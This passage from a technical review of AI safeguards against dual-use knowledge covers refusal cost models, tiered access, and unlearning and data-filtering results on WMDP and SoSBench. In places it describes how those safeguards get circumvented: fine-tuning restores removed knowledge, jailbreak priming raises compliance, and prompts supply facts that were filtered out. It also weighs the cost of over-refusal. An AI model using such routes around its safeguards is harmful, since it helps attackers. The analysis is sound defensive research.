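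The argument applies equally to refusal training and to filters that read only the text. These methods have one advantage over unlearning because they can respond to context the user supplies. A user who mentions a farm might get a fuller answer about sprayers, but an attacker can also claim to have a farm. This lie would fail against a model that had truly lost the knowledge, but an honest farmer could not get the answer from that model either, even by explaining the purpose.

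A simple calculation shows what this costs. Suppose that one in 1,000 people who send a certain request is malicious. A full answer is worth 1 unit to each legitimate user and causes 2,000 units of harm when it goes to the malicious one. Let $p$ be the malicious share, $b$ the benefit and $h$ the harm, and let $s$ and $t$ be the shares of the benefit and the harm that a given kind of answer retains. The average value per request is

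$$V = (1-p)\,s\,b - p\,t\,h.$$

For a full answer, $s$ and $t$ are both 1, so the value is $0.999 - 2 = -1.001$. A refusal is worth 0. A partial answer that keeps 70% of the benefit and 10% of the harm is worth $0.6993 - 0.2 = 0.4993$. If the only options here are a full answer and a refusal, refusing is better, but it gives up the roughly 0.5 per request that a partial answer would provide.

The best response depends heavily on the harm. The table changes only that number.

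| Harm per malicious answer | Full answer | Partial answer | Withholding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | +0.80 | +0.68 | 0 |
| 2,000 | −1.00 | +0.50 | 0 |
| 20,000 | −19.00 | −1.30 | 0 |

With these shares, a partial answer is best when the harm is between 333 and 6,993 times the benefit. Below that range the full answer is better, and above it the developer should withhold everything. The malicious share matters just as much. If it were one in 10,000 and the harm were still 2,000 times the benefit, a full answer would be worth +0.80 and a partial one +0.68.

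All of these inputs are invented, and a developer would struggle to estimate the real ones. The harm should include only what the answer adds to information an attacker could easily find elsewhere. Giving refusal a value of 0 also ignores the possibility that an unlearned model gives the farmer a confident but wrong answer, which could be worse than no answer.

The calculation does not rule out unlearning either. If training could remove the few details that cause most of the harm and leave the rest, the unlearned model would give the partial answer. This works only if the dangerous parts can be separated from the useful ones. A general explanation of how sprayers work may be separable from details that matter only for an attack, but a sorted list of profiles has no separate dangerous part to remove. The later section on safe-completion training covers how a model can learn to give partial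 answers.

### Knowledge too dangerous for anyone

One reply is that some knowledge is so dangerous that a developer should remove it for everyone. The calculation supports this when the possible harm is very large. If a malicious answer caused a million units of harm, even the partial answer would lead to an average loss of about 99 units per request. Treating the two users alike would then be right, because no plausible benefit to the legitimate users could make up for the harm.

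This reply needs a way to identify such knowledge. *Blind Refusal* (2026), a paper on models that refuse to help people get around unjust or absurd rules, calls knowledge independently dangerous if it has serious potential for harm when taken from a helpful answer and used in a completely different context. The paper's categories of such knowledge include weapons, controlled substances, cybersecurity and biological or chemical agents.

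The test excludes many ambiguous requests from removal. A loan decision or a list sorted by nationality contains no dangerous method, so developers have to prevent the harm by other means. But passing the test is not enough to justify removal. Knowledge of how to exploit a software flaw passes because it is dangerous in other contexts, and yet the people who repair software need it. A developer would also have to consider how many legitimate users depend on such knowledge and how much they would lose.

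Wybitul suggests that experts divide a dangerous subject into smaller pieces and judge each one by how often it serves harmless and harmful purposes. As evidence that this is sometimes possible, he cites the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lists the precursors of controlled chemicals as well as the chemicals themselves. He also accepts that some harmful applications may consist entirely of pieces that harmless work requires, and removal would be a poor fit for those applications.

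### Different safeguards for verified users

Another reply is to give verified users a separate model that keeps the knowledge. A farmer's verified account would then distinguish the farmer from an attacker who sends the same request. Wybitul proposes sorting a model's outputs into categories and attaching a form of verification to each. In his biology example, basic knowledge stays open to everyone, moderate-risk protocols require proof of identity, and high-risk material requires a biosafety certificate. He puts the one-time cost of an identity check at less than $2 per user.

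Wybitul considers separate models robust against attack but impractical, because a provider might have to train and maintain dozens of versions. He prefers a single model with either external filters or removable expert modules, which are small parts of the network that would hold the restricted knowledge. Nobody has tested the modules for this purpose. Filters already exist, but an attacker may be able to evade one that is less capable than the model it monitors.

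Verification also makes mistakes. Suppose that in the original case half of the legitimate users and one in twenty of the malicious ones get full answers, and everyone else gets a refusal. The value per request is then $0.4995 - 0.1$, or about +0.40, which is less than the value of giving everyone a partial answer. Giving the unverified users a partial answer instead of a refusal raises the value to about +0.56. Under these assumptions, verification works better combined with partial answers than in place of them.

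Anthropic introduced a version of tiered access in 2026. Its announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, described two products built on the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for general use, and Mythos 5 had some safeguards lifted for a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. According to TechSpot, requests that trigger Fable 5's safeguards go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic tuned the safeguards conservatively and acknowledged that they would sometimes catch harmless requests, but reported that they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. That figure includes requests the safeguards correctly caught, so it isn't an over-refusal rate and can't be compared with the XSTest results.

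In September, Anthropic (2026) again described Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 as two configurations of one model. Mythos 5.1 has more permissive safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, and only vetted individuals and organisations can use it directly. eWeek's *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026) reported that access was limited at first to certain organisations in the United States. A qualified researcher elsewhere would therefore face the same restrictions as an unknown user. Wybitul anticipated this problem and proposed that providers approve such people manually, but warned that linking real identities to requests creates a risk of surveillance.

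These products keep the dual-use knowledge in the shared model and vary the safeguards around it. If Anthropic had removed the knowledge from the weights, it would have needed a second set of weights for the vetted users. This shows that a developer can act on information about the user without unlearning, but not how often the vetting admits the wrong people or excludes the right ones.

Tiered access also depends on the developer keeping control of the weights. When a developer publishes them, anyone can run the model without the external filters and account checks. The developer can still withhold a more knowledgeable version, but every user of the published one has the same access to whatever it contains. Safe Unlearning, RMU and Circuit Breaker have mostly been tested on open-weight models, where the developer has to choose before release between helping the farmer and stopping the attacker.

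## Differences between domains: RMU on WMDP and SoSBench

Shi and colleagues said that CKU's effectiveness varies between domains, but they published no results by domain. Such results exist for RMU, the method that pushes a model's hidden states on harmful text toward a random point. On multiple-choice questions, RMU removed most of the measured knowledge in biology and cybersecurity. When another team sent RMU models open-ended requests for harmful help in six sciences, the models became safer only in biology, and one of them improved only slightly there.

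### The WMDP benchmark

Li and colleagues released the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP) together with RMU. It has 3,668 four-option multiple-choice questions, with 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. Academics and technical consultants worked out how an attacker might use a language model in each field, then wrote questions about what the attacker would need to know. At least two experts from different organisations checked every question.

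A public test of dangerous knowledge could spread that knowledge, so WMDP's questions cover only material close to it, such as earlier research it builds on. Experts also flagged sensitive questions for removal. Li and colleagues argue that a model with a low score probably lacks what an attacker needs. A high score is weaker evidence of danger, because the model may be unable to combine the facts into a working plan.

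The WMDP paper applied unlearning to biology and cybersecurity but not chemistry, because it was unclear whether the safety benefit would outweigh the loss of general ability. The biology forget set consisted of research papers, including those used to write the WMDP questions. The cybersecurity set consisted of passages on offensive techniques from the code-sharing site GitHub that a language model rated 9 or 10 out of 10 for technical detail. Neither set contained the WMDP questions themselves.

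The retain set was Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Li and colleagues had also gathered ordinary biology and computing texts as retain data, but RMU worked better when the retain set differed clearly from the forget set. With similar texts, the model could relearn what it was supposed to forget.

### Scores before and after RMU

The table shows the accuracy of three open models, in per cent, before and after RMU. The last five rows come from MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge.

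| Test | Zephyr-7B | Yi-34B | Mixtral-8x7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology | 63.7 → 31.2 | 75.3 → 30.7 | 74.8 → 34.0 |
| WMDP cybersecurity | 44.0 → 28.2 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 |
| WMDP chemistry | 45.8 → 45.8 | 58.6 → 55.4 | 55.2 → 54.7 |
| College biology | 68.1 → 63.2 | 88.9 → 84.0 | 82.6 → 81.3 |
| Virology | 52.4 → 25.9 | 57.2 → 22.3 | 50.0 → 34.3 |
| College computer science | 50.0 → 49.0 | 63.0 → 57.0 | 64.0 → 67.0 |
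| Computer security | 65.0 → 45.0 | 84.0 → 46.0 | 80.0 → 58.0 |
| All of MMLU | 58.1 → 57.1 | 72.6 → 70.6 | 68.2 → 67.1 |

These scores are from 2024, and newer models have long overtaken the ones tested. GPT-4, which Li and colleagues included for comparison, scored 82.2% in biology, 55.3% in cybersecurity and 64.7% in chemistry.

Biology scores fell about twice as far as cybersecurity scores, which might suggest that biology is easier to unlearn. But a model that guesses scores 25%, so only accuracy above that level indicates knowledge. If $a_0$ is accuracy before unlearning and $a_1$ accuracy after it, the share of this knowledge that a model loses is

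$$R = \frac{a_0 - a_1}{a_0 - 25}.$$

For Zephyr, $R$ is 32.5/38.7 = 84% in biology and 15.8/19.0 = 83% in cybersecurity. Across the three models, it ranges from 82% to 89% in biology and from 79% to 84% in cybersecurity. Most of the apparent difference between the domains therefore comes from differences in the models' accuracy before unlearning.

Chemistry scores barely changed, as expected for a subject outside the forget sets. This also suggests that RMU did not simply damage the models. By contrast, SSD, an older method that weakens the weights most important to the forget set, lowered Zephyr's chemistry score from 45.8% to 33.8% and its MMLU score from 58.1% to 40.7%. The gradient-ascent method of Yao and colleagues did worse still, leaving Zephyr with 59.5% in hazardous biology and the lowest possible MT-Bench score for conversation.

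RMU was much less precise on subjects close to its targets. Zephyr's accuracy on ordinary virology fell almost to chance, so it lost a larger share of its knowledge there than on the hazardous biology questions. Yi-34B lost 38 points in computer security. Li and colleagues acknowledge that RMU removes too much here, and point out that using Wikitext as the retain set does not specify exactly which knowledge the model should keep. A nurse with a question about vaccines or a programmer fixing a login page would probably notice this loss, but it is not visible in the average over all of MMLU.

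Li and colleagues propose RMU for models that a company runs on its own servers. They applied RMU to Mistral-7B, then fine-tuned the model on the cybersecurity forget set, and its WMDP score recovered. The model may have learned the material again from the fine-tuning text. Even so, once a model's weights are published, RMU gives little protection against an attacker who can collect similar text and train the model on it.

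### Harmful requests in six sciences

The WMDP questions are safe to answer, so they don't test whether a model would help someone do harm. Jiang, Ma and colleagues (2025) tested this in *SoSBENCH* with 3,000 harmful requests, 500 each in biology, chemistry, medicine, pharmacology, physics and psychology. They drew up lists of hazardous substances, diseases and technologies from laws and official standards, such as a fire-safety code that grades chemicals by flammability. For chemicals and drugs, they added synonyms, trade names and formulas, so a model often needs scientific knowledge to recognise the hazard. A language model then worked these terms into requests and varied the wording.

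The policy violation rate is the percentage of requests that get a response GPT-5 classified as forbidden, using detailed instructions. Its labels matched human labels about 85% of the time. The table shows the rate before and after RMU.

| Domain | Zephyr-7B | Mixtral-8x7B |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | 93.0 → 87.0 | 79.2 → 57.2 |
| Chemistry | 75.0 → 77.8 | 67.0 → 65.8 |
| Medicine | 91.0 → 90.6 | 84.2 → 83.2 |
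| Pharmacology | 98.0 → 97.8 | 96.0 → 97.4 |
| Physics | 91.4 → 92.2 | 77.4 → 80.4 |
| Psychology | 93.6 → 92.4 | 79.6 → 80.8 |
| Overall | 90.3 → 89.6 | 80.6 → 77.5 |

Jiang and colleagues conclude that the small gains come mainly from weaker performance in biology and that the safety benefit does not transfer to other subjects. The counts support this conclusion. Mixtral gave 110 fewer forbidden responses in biology and 17 more in the other five domains combined. Zephyr gave 30 fewer in biology and nine more in the other five. With 500 requests per domain, changes of up to three points could easily be due to chance, so the results outside biology are consistent with no effect.

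Jiang and colleagues describe the models they tested as having unlearned biology, chemistry and "cybernetics". They probably used the models that Li and colleagues had released, because the MMLU scores in the two studies match exactly. Li and colleagues never applied RMU to chemistry, so if the models are the same, the flat chemistry results do not count as a failed attempt to unlearn it. SoSBench also has no cybersecurity requests, so it tests only half of what RMU was meant to remove.

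The biology results are harder to explain. Zephyr lost 84% of its measured knowledge of hazardous biology but still gave forbidden responses to 87% of the biology requests. Mixtral lost a similar share, 82%, yet its rate of forbidden responses fell almost four times as far as Zephyr's. The drop in multiple-choice score was therefore a poor predictor of how much safer each model's responses became.

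The scoring may be part of the explanation. The instructions to GPT-5 count any direct compliance as a violation, even if the response is only partly correct. A model that had lost the relevant facts but still complied could give a useless answer and receive the same label as before. The instructions also define only two kinds of safe response, a refusal and a refusal with safe guidance, and the gibberish that RMU sometimes produces is neither. The violation rate may therefore understate how much RMU reduced the practical value of the answers.

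Violation rates also differ between domains in models that have not undergone unlearning. GPT-5 gave forbidden responses to 10.8% of the biology requests and 41.8% of the pharmacology requests. Pharmacology was the worst domain for most of the 26 models in the main comparison, which Jiang and colleagues attribute to the sparse coverage of such subjects in earlier safety tests. Researchers who measured a high violation rate in pharmacology only after unlearning could easily attribute it to the wrong cause.

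### Harmless answers from ignorance

A model may give a harmless response to a SoSBench request because it refuses or because it lacks the knowledge to give a harmful one. Jiang and colleagues call these cases Harmless-Known and Harmless-Unknown. To separate them, they took the scientific terms from a harmful request and asked the model whether it had the knowledge to answer harmless questions about those terms. If the model answered yes, they counted its earlier response as Harmless-Known.

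In five models, few of the harmless responses fell into the Harmless-Unknown group. Jiang and colleagues conclude that these models usually know the subject and refuse because of their safety training.

The conclusion depends on the models' self-reports. A model can claim knowledge it lacks, and these errors would inflate the Harmless-Known group. Knowing a term also requires much less than carrying out the harmful task. A model may know that a certain compound is a fertiliser without being able to explain how a factory makes it, and its "yes" would still count. Jiang and colleagues call this a pilot study.

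They did not use the distinction to explain their RMU results, where it would have been most useful. Mixtral may have avoided 110 violations in biology because it had lost knowledge, begun refusing requests or produced broken output. Self-reports would be a weak test, since a model may still say it can answer after unlearning has damaged its answers. Harmless questions with known answers would be a better test. If Mixtral refused a request about a disease but could still explain how that disease spreads and how doctors treat it, it probably did not refuse out of ignorance of the disease.

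### Possible causes of the differences

**Coverage of the forget set.** The simplest explanation is that RMU affects the subjects in its forget set and little else. Chemistry scores on WMDP and violation rates in five SoSBench domains fit this explanation well. Coverage may also explain why, within biology, RMU helped less on SoSBench than on WMDP. The forget set included the papers behind the WMDP questions, while the SoSBench requests started from a list of infectious and parasitic diseases, and those papers may not discuss many of them. In RippleBench, accuracy also fell much less on new questions about the same topics than on the original WMDP questions.

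These comparisons only indirectly test whether coverage by the forget set explains the differences, because the domains also differ in other ways. A direct test would train one copy of a model to forget biology papers and another to forget chemistry papers, then give both copies the same requests. If coverage explains the differences, each copy should give fewer harmful answers in the subject it was trained to forget. Neither Li and colleagues nor Jiang and colleagues ran this experiment.

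The kind of text in the forget set may matter as much as its subject. When Zhang and colleagues applied RMU to Mistral-7B, using answers to harmful requests on many subjects as the forget set, the model gave harmful answers to almost none of the plain, unseen requests. Zephyr, which is built on an earlier version of Mistral-7B, still complied with most harmful requests after RMU with scientific papers and code as the forget set. The results are not directly comparable because the requests and scoring rules differed, but they suggest that training on harmful answers suppresses such answers in general, while training on papers affects the model's knowledge of a field.

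Dual-use knowledge overlaps with ordinary science and programming, so removing it also harms legitimate work, as RMU's losses in virology and computer security show. But scores in college biology and college computer science, which are further from the forget sets, fell by at most six points.

It is less clear that overlap makes some domains harder to unlearn than others. Li and colleagues consider cybersecurity especially dual-use, yet their models lost nearly the same share of hazardous knowledge there as in biology. They did not try unlearning chemistry, partly because they feared that overlap would cause the model to lose harmless knowledge too, so there is no result for the domain where overlap worried them most. The choice of retain set also complicates the comparison. With ordinary virology texts in the retain set, RMU might have done less damage or removed less of the hazardous knowledge.

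Some harm depends on facts that people can look up, and some depends on an ability such as writing persuasively or finding errors in code. Only 0.2% of the SoSBench requests ask mainly for facts. GPT-4.1 classified 37.1% as asking the model to write something for misuse, 24.1% as asking for instructions and 18.3% as asking for advice or planning. A model could write a misleading leaflet about a disease with hardly any knowledge of biology, so unlearning the content of research papers would not stop it. If many of the biology requests are of this kind, that would help explain why Zephyr improved so little.

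Jiang and colleagues did not report RMU's results by type of task, so their study does not test this explanation. They could test it without training a new model by sorting the 500 biology requests by task and comparing each task's violation rate before and after unlearning. A large drop for technical instructions and none for misuse writing would support the explanation.

Zephyr's results on WMDP hint that RMU can disrupt skills as well. The cybersecurity section includes 598 questions that give the model a piece of source code or a record of network traffic to interpret, so it can rely less on memory. If Zephyr's accuracy on these questions had started at its average of 44% and stayed there, while its accuracy on all the others fell to chance, it would have scored 30.7% in total. It scored 28.2%, so if the assumption about its starting accuracy is right, it lost at least some of its ability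 to interpret code and traffic, or that ability was blocked.

This would fit the finding that RMU works largely by adding noise when it detects a harmful context. The noise could spoil an answer about security code even if the model's knowledge of programming were intact. Accuracy for each type of question would be better evidence, but the published table gives only totals.

### Searching for knowledge holes

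RMU's damage to virology was visible because MMLU happens to include a virology section. *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs* describes a search for losses that fixed tests miss. It defines a knowledge hole as a valid question that the original model answers well and the unlearned model answers badly. The answer must also not be available from the forget set, so that the loss counts as unintended.

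The study tested four methods: RMU, NPO with a retain term, Yao and colleagues' method, and gradient ascent with a penalty for changing the output on harmless text. The forget set for RMU was biology text from WMDP. For the other three, it was 50 harmful samples on subjects such as weapons and drug abuse.

The search began with adjacent knowledge, meaning harmless questions built on keywords from the forget set. If a harmful text contained the word "mix", for example, a language model might write a question about mixing ingredients in cooking. The researchers took five keywords from each of 200 biology samples for RMU and four from each of the 50 harmful samples for the other methods. Before filtering, this gave 1,000 questions for RMU and 200 for the other methods.

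To find failures on less related subjects, which the paper calls latent knowledge, they trained a second language model to write questions that the unlearned model would answer badly. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many outputs and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. For a question $q$ and the unlearned model's response $r$, the main part of the reward was

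$$J(q,r)=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } q \text{ is not a valid question}\\ 10 & \text{if } q \text{ is valid and } r \text{ is gibberish}\\ c(q,r) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The score $c$ runs from 0 to 9 and is higher for worse responses. The question writer also earned a bonus for variety, since it could otherwise have repeated one successful question. The researchers collected the questions that had earned a reward of 10. GPT-4o mini filtered both sets of questions, removing those that were invalid or answerable from the forget set.

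Response quality was scored separately from 1 to 10. The unlearned models scored 1 on 75.2% of the adjacent questions and on up to 98.7% of the latent ones, although the original model could answer them. Responses that scored 1 were typically incomplete or gibberish.

The higher figure is a poor estimate of how often an ordinary user would get gibberish. The latent questions were in the test set because an unlearned model had already answered them with gibberish, so a rate near 100% was almost guaranteed. They do prove that unlearning can break answers on subjects far from the forget set. The share of all attempted questions that led to gibberish would be a better estimate of how common this is, though still too high, because the question writer was learning to find failures.

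The 75.2% figure is more informative, because the choice of adjacent questions did not depend on how any unlearned model responded. It conflicts sharply with Zhang and colleagues' finding that their Llama model usefully answered 97% of harmless questions near its forget set. Differences in training could explain the conflict. Safe Unlearning includes refusal training and a retain set of general dialogues. In the knowledge-hole study, the three methods other than RMU had only TruthfulQA questions as their retain set, and training continued until no response to the harmful samples counted as harmful.

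TruthfulQA was also the test of general knowledge for those three methods, so their scores came from the same questions that training had protected. A developer who looked only at these scores would have concluded that the models were almost undamaged.

The researchers tried to fill the holes by training the models once on the failed questions, and also by adding the questions to the retain set, unlearning again and repeating the search. Both approaches made it harder to keep the harmful content suppressed, and new holes appeared as old ones closed. A longer retain set therefore doesn't fully repair the damage RMU did in virology, though the study doesn't rule out that a much larger and better-chosen one could.

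### Orthogonal boundary unlearning

Another approach mathematically limits the changes to the model so that they cannot affect how it processes harmless text from the same field. Ronchetti (2026) developed such a method for cybersecurity and other dual-use subjects in *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models*. The method uses pairs of similar requests, one harmful and one harmless, such as one about attacking a piece of software and one about checking that a repair works.

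The method first runs 2,076 of the harmless requests through the model and records the input $h$ that a chosen layer receives for each token. It combines the $N$ inputs in a matrix:

$$K = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} h_i h_i^{\top}$$

The eigenvectors of $K$ are the directions along which the harmless inputs lie, and the eigenvalues measure how strongly the inputs use each direction. Ronchetti keeps the smallest number of directions that accounts for 95% of the total, writes them as the columns of a matrix $V$, and forms the projection $P = I - VV^{\top}$. Every change $\Delta W$ to the layer's weights $W$ passes through this projection:

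$$W' = W + \Delta W P$$

For any input that lies entirely along the protected directions, $Ph = 0$, so $W'h = Wh$ and the layer's output doesn't change. Suppose each input consists of two numbers, (3, 0) for harmless requests and (3, 1) for a harmful one. The projection turns these into (0, 0) and (0, 1). Training can then use the second number to change the model's response to the harmful request without changing its responses to the harmless ones. If the harmful request also gave (3, 0), training could not change this layer's output for it. The method can therefore act only where the layer's inputs for harmful text differ from those for harmless text.

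Unlike CKU, which freezes individual weights, Ronchetti's projection protects the layer's output, at least for the part of each input that the 95% covers. In the layers he edited, the protected directions took up only 8% of the available dimensions on average, which left most of them free for unlearning.

Ronchetti tested two versions on four models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. One version trains small adapters by gradient ascent, with a limit on the loss, on 800 passages from WMDP's cybersecurity forget set. The other computes the change to the weights in a single step without training. The table shows the trained version's results before and after unlearning, in per cent. The harmful requests come from 519 pairs that Ronchetti held back for testing.

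| Model | Harmful requests answered | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 22.5 → 3.9 | 49.3 → 48.0 | 73.9 → 72.9 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 30.6 → 23.3 | 41.1 → 40.6 | 57.1 → 56.3 |
| Granite-4.2-3B | 78.0 → 66.9 | 38.4 → 28.1 | 52.4 → 32.3 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 98.8 → 99.6 | 42.7 → 42.1 | 58.0 → 58.2 |

On Qwen3.5, the method greatly reduced compliance with harmful requests while hardly changing the model's knowledge of the subject. Ronchetti concludes that it mainly steers the model toward refusing rather than erasing the hazardous facts. The training text contained no refusals, so the model must have relied on refusals it had learned earlier. SmolLM3, which almost never refused beforehand, did not start refusing. A dependence on existing refusal behaviour could also help explain the SoSBench results, since Zephyr had refused fewer requests than Mixtral before RMU and gained less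 from it.

Granite's score for hazardous cybersecurity knowledge (WMDP) fell by 10 points, but its score for general knowledge (MMLU) fell by 20. Ronchetti found that whenever the WMDP score dropped substantially, the MMLU score dropped too. Protecting 99% of the harmless inputs instead of 95% raised Granite's MMLU score from 32.3% to 43.3%, but it also raised the WMDP score from 28.1% to 33.3%.

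RMU cut Zephyr's cybersecurity score by almost 16 points while lowering its MMLU score by one point, so the two kinds of knowledge may still be separable. The models and methods differ in too many ways for a clean comparison, but one possible reason for the different results is that RMU edits early or middle layers, while Ronchetti edited only the last quarter, by which point the model may already have computed the answer.

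The evidence that harmless abilities survived is also limited. All four models answered over 99% of the harmless requests after unlearning, but Ronchetti counted whether a model complied, not whether its answer was correct. A copy of Qwen3.5 that he trained without the projection did equally well on this measure, so the test cannot show that the projection protected those abilities.

The unprotected copy answered 4.2% of the plain harmful requests, and the protected one answered 1.5%. Under in-context priming, a jailbreak method, the protected copy answered between 10% and 16%, while the unprotected one answered less than 1%. The unmodified Qwen3.5 answered 17.9% of the plain requests in this test but 22.5% of the same 519 requests in the table above, so differences of a few points between versions may mean little.

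Ronchetti also fine-tuned the unlearned Qwen3.5 models on hazardous text to see whether the knowledge would return. The protected versions had recovered none of their lost accuracy after 100 steps, while the unprotected copy had recovered half within 30 steps. But the protected versions had lost only about one point on WMDP, or roughly 20 questions, so there was little to recover. Ronchetti acknowledges this and suggests longer tests on more models.

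The experiments unlearned only cybersecurity text, so they do not compare domains, and they do not compare the method directly with RMU. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* reports that another projection-based method lowers WMDP scores more than RMU does in both biology and cybersecurity, with slightly higher accuracy on MMLU, on Zephyr-7B and the smaller Phi-1.5B. These are again multiple-choice results, and RMU's own multiple-choice scores gave little indication of how Zephyr would respond to harmful requests.

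## Complex requests that bring their own information: the Deep Ignorance models

Shi and colleagues warned that CKU may struggle in "highly complex" contexts, but they didn't explain what makes a context complex. A request might need several steps of reasoning, such as a question about which river runs through a certain composer's birthplace. It might combine parts that are harmless separately. Or it might come with documents or search results that contain the facts the model lacks. In each case, the model may be able to work out or read an answer it cannot recall.

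### Stored facts and supplied facts

Unlearning changes a model's weights, but the model can still use information in its prompt, which researchers call in-context learning. For example, if a model has lost every fact about potassium nitrate and a user pastes in an encyclopedia article about it, the model can still find the substance's uses in the article. The model needs the same reading skill to summarise a contract or answer a question about a train timetable, so a developer cannot remove that skill without making the model useless.

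In *UnUnlearning*, Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024) argue that in-context learning undermines unlearning as a way to control what a model can do. They imagine a model that has learned features such as ear, eye, tail, big and striped. An animal with an ear, an eye and a tail is a cat, and a big, striped cat is a tiger. Even if a developer removes the concept of a tiger perfectly, the model still has every feature that defines one. A user can then describe a big, striped cat, give it a new name and ask questions about it.

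The developer could try to remove the features too, but each of a tiger's features also belongs to some permitted animal. Removing "big" or "striped" would damage the concept of a zebra, and removing any of the other three would damage the concept of a cat.

Shumailov and colleagues call the return of forgotten knowledge through the prompt "ununlearning". If $M$ is the original model, $\hat{M}$ the unlearned one, $\hat{X}$ the forbidden material and $c$ a suitable context, then

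$$\hat{M}(c + \hat{X}) \approx M(\hat{X}).$$

A better unlearning algorithm would not solve this problem. Ideally, unlearning produces a model indistinguishable from one trained without the forbidden material, but even that model could learn about tigers from the prompt.

Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers still need content filtering, which means checking the queries a model receives and the responses it gives. They expect filters to have limits too, because whether a query is harmful can depend on its context. They also consider teaching the model that a subject is off limits. This requires the developer to foresee the harmful uses, and a malicious user can learn from a refusal which ideas are worth pursuing.

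The paper presents no experiments, and its example is unusually favourable to its argument because one line is enough to define a tiger. If a prompt had to contain everything the developer removed, the person writing it would already have the knowledge. Ununlearning is most worrying when a short context lets the model do much more. Whether it does depends on how much related knowledge the model keeps and how well it reasons.

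### Training without the hazardous text

The models in the earlier sections learned hazardous material and then went through unlearning, so incomplete removal could explain any failure. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by filtering the material out before training. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. The first 500 billion were web text, and the last 50 billion included more scientific and instructional text. They trained one model on unfiltered data and the others on filtered versions of it.

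Both filters flagged any document that contained at least two of 6,178 technical terms, which a language model had extracted from the papers in WMDP's biology forget set. The strong filter dropped every flagged document, 8.42% of the total in the first phase and 9.36% in the second. The weak filter did the same in the first phase. In the second, it passed flagged documents to a small classifier and dropped only those the classifier labelled hazardous, 4.96% of the total.

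The list was deliberately broad. In a test on labelled documents, it caught 98% of the relevant ones, but more than half of the documents it flagged were harmless. Even the most compute-intensive version of the filter added less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

O'Brien and colleagues then tested the models' unaided knowledge with WMDP's biology questions. They found that always choosing the longest option gives a score of 46%, far above chance. To reduce this problem, they removed 405 questions that three other models had all answered correctly from the options alone. They also ran a version in which the options never appear together. They measured the probability the model assigned to each answer separately and counted the most probable one as its choice.

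| Test, accuracy (%) | Unfiltered | Weak filter | Strong filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology, all questions | 52.8 | 41.2 | 39.9 |
| Without the 405 shortcut questions | 43.0 | 34.0 | 35.4 |
| Options not shown together | 36.3 | 26.8 | 24.4 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 44.9 | 44.8 | 43.2 |

When the options did not appear together, both filtered models scored close to chance, so they probably knew little of the tested material. They kept nearly all their general knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues also gave the unfiltered model and the weakly filtered one extra practice with multiple-choice questions. Both gained about two points on the questions without shortcuts, so unfamiliarity with the format doesn't explain the gap between them.

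On the full set of questions, the filtered models still scored about 40%, probably in part because they could exploit clues in the answer options. The models that Li and colleagues unlearned with RMU scored only 31% to 34%. A model that had only lost the facts should still have been able to use such clues, so RMU's lower scores fit the earlier evidence that it works partly through disruption. The comparison is loose, because the original models differed and the filter may have missed some hazardous text.

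Further training gave stronger evidence that the filtered models lacked the knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned them on about 300 million tokens of the hazardous biology papers, over 10,000 steps. The models' scores rose but stayed noticeably below those of the unfiltered model. A model protected by Circuit Breaker soon returned to the unfiltered model's level. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles also undid Circuit Breaker, as one would expect if the knowledge had only been suppressed, but it left the filtered models' scores unchanged.

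O'Brien and colleagues also tried adding false information to the training data. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the hazardous papers with errors, then mixed the altered papers into the final phase of training. This gave no clear benefit over filtering alone and often raised the models' scores on hazardous biology. The researchers suspect that text that sounded like biology helped the models exploit clues in the test.

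### The open-book test

O'Brien and colleagues tested whether the Deep Ignorance models could use hazardous information from the prompt. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 multiple-choice questions, each based on the abstract of a different paper in the biology forget set. The questions were meant to be ones that an expert could answer unaided but a non-expert could answer only with the abstract. They tested each model twice, once without the relevant abstract and once with it in the prompt.

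The filtered models scored close to chance when they answered from memory, but almost as well as the unfiltered model when they were given the abstracts. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a shorter account of the study by the non-profit research group that co-led it, compares providing the abstracts to using a search tool that always returns the right document. It suggests that a small gap remains because the best answers may combine stored knowledge with what the document provides.

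This finding supports the central claim of *UnUnlearning* with models that come close to the ideal result of unlearning. The models knew almost none of the tested facts, but this did little to stop them from using those facts when a document supplied them.

However, the test covers only a simple use of documents. O'Brien and colleagues wanted questions that a non-expert could answer easily with the abstract, so a model mostly had to find and understand one passage. Planning a project from twenty papers that partly disagree would require much more background knowledge, and a filtered model might do much worse at it than an unfiltered one. The models were also small and had no instruction training. The unfiltered one scored 52.8% on WMDP biology, against 72.4% for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Larger models usually read and reason better, so they might make more use of supplied documents.

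Circuit Breaker had the opposite strengths to data filtering. When O'Brien and colleagues added it to the filtered models, the models were less likely to answer correctly, even with the abstract in the prompt. Suppression worked better here than a real lack of knowledge because Circuit Breaker disrupts hidden states wherever the hazardous text comes from.

This defence blocks a vaccine researcher as well as an attacker, and the open-book test included no ordinary biology, so it does not show how much other legitimate work is affected. When O'Brien and colleagues also fine-tuned the models on hazardous text before supplying the abstracts, no combination of defences worked.

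How well filtering works also seems to depend on whether the harm requires precise knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues tested two 1.7-billion-parameter models from another team, which had filtered toxic and generally harmful text out of one model's training data. The filtered model resisted harmful fine-tuning only slightly better than the unfiltered one and was much more vulnerable to prompts containing examples of harmful answers. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering can block facts that appear in a small share of documents, but not a tendency such as toxicity or willingness to help with harmful requests. Open-ended requests, discussed earlier, pose a similar difficulty, since they also need few specific facts.

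### Harm from combinations of harmless knowledge

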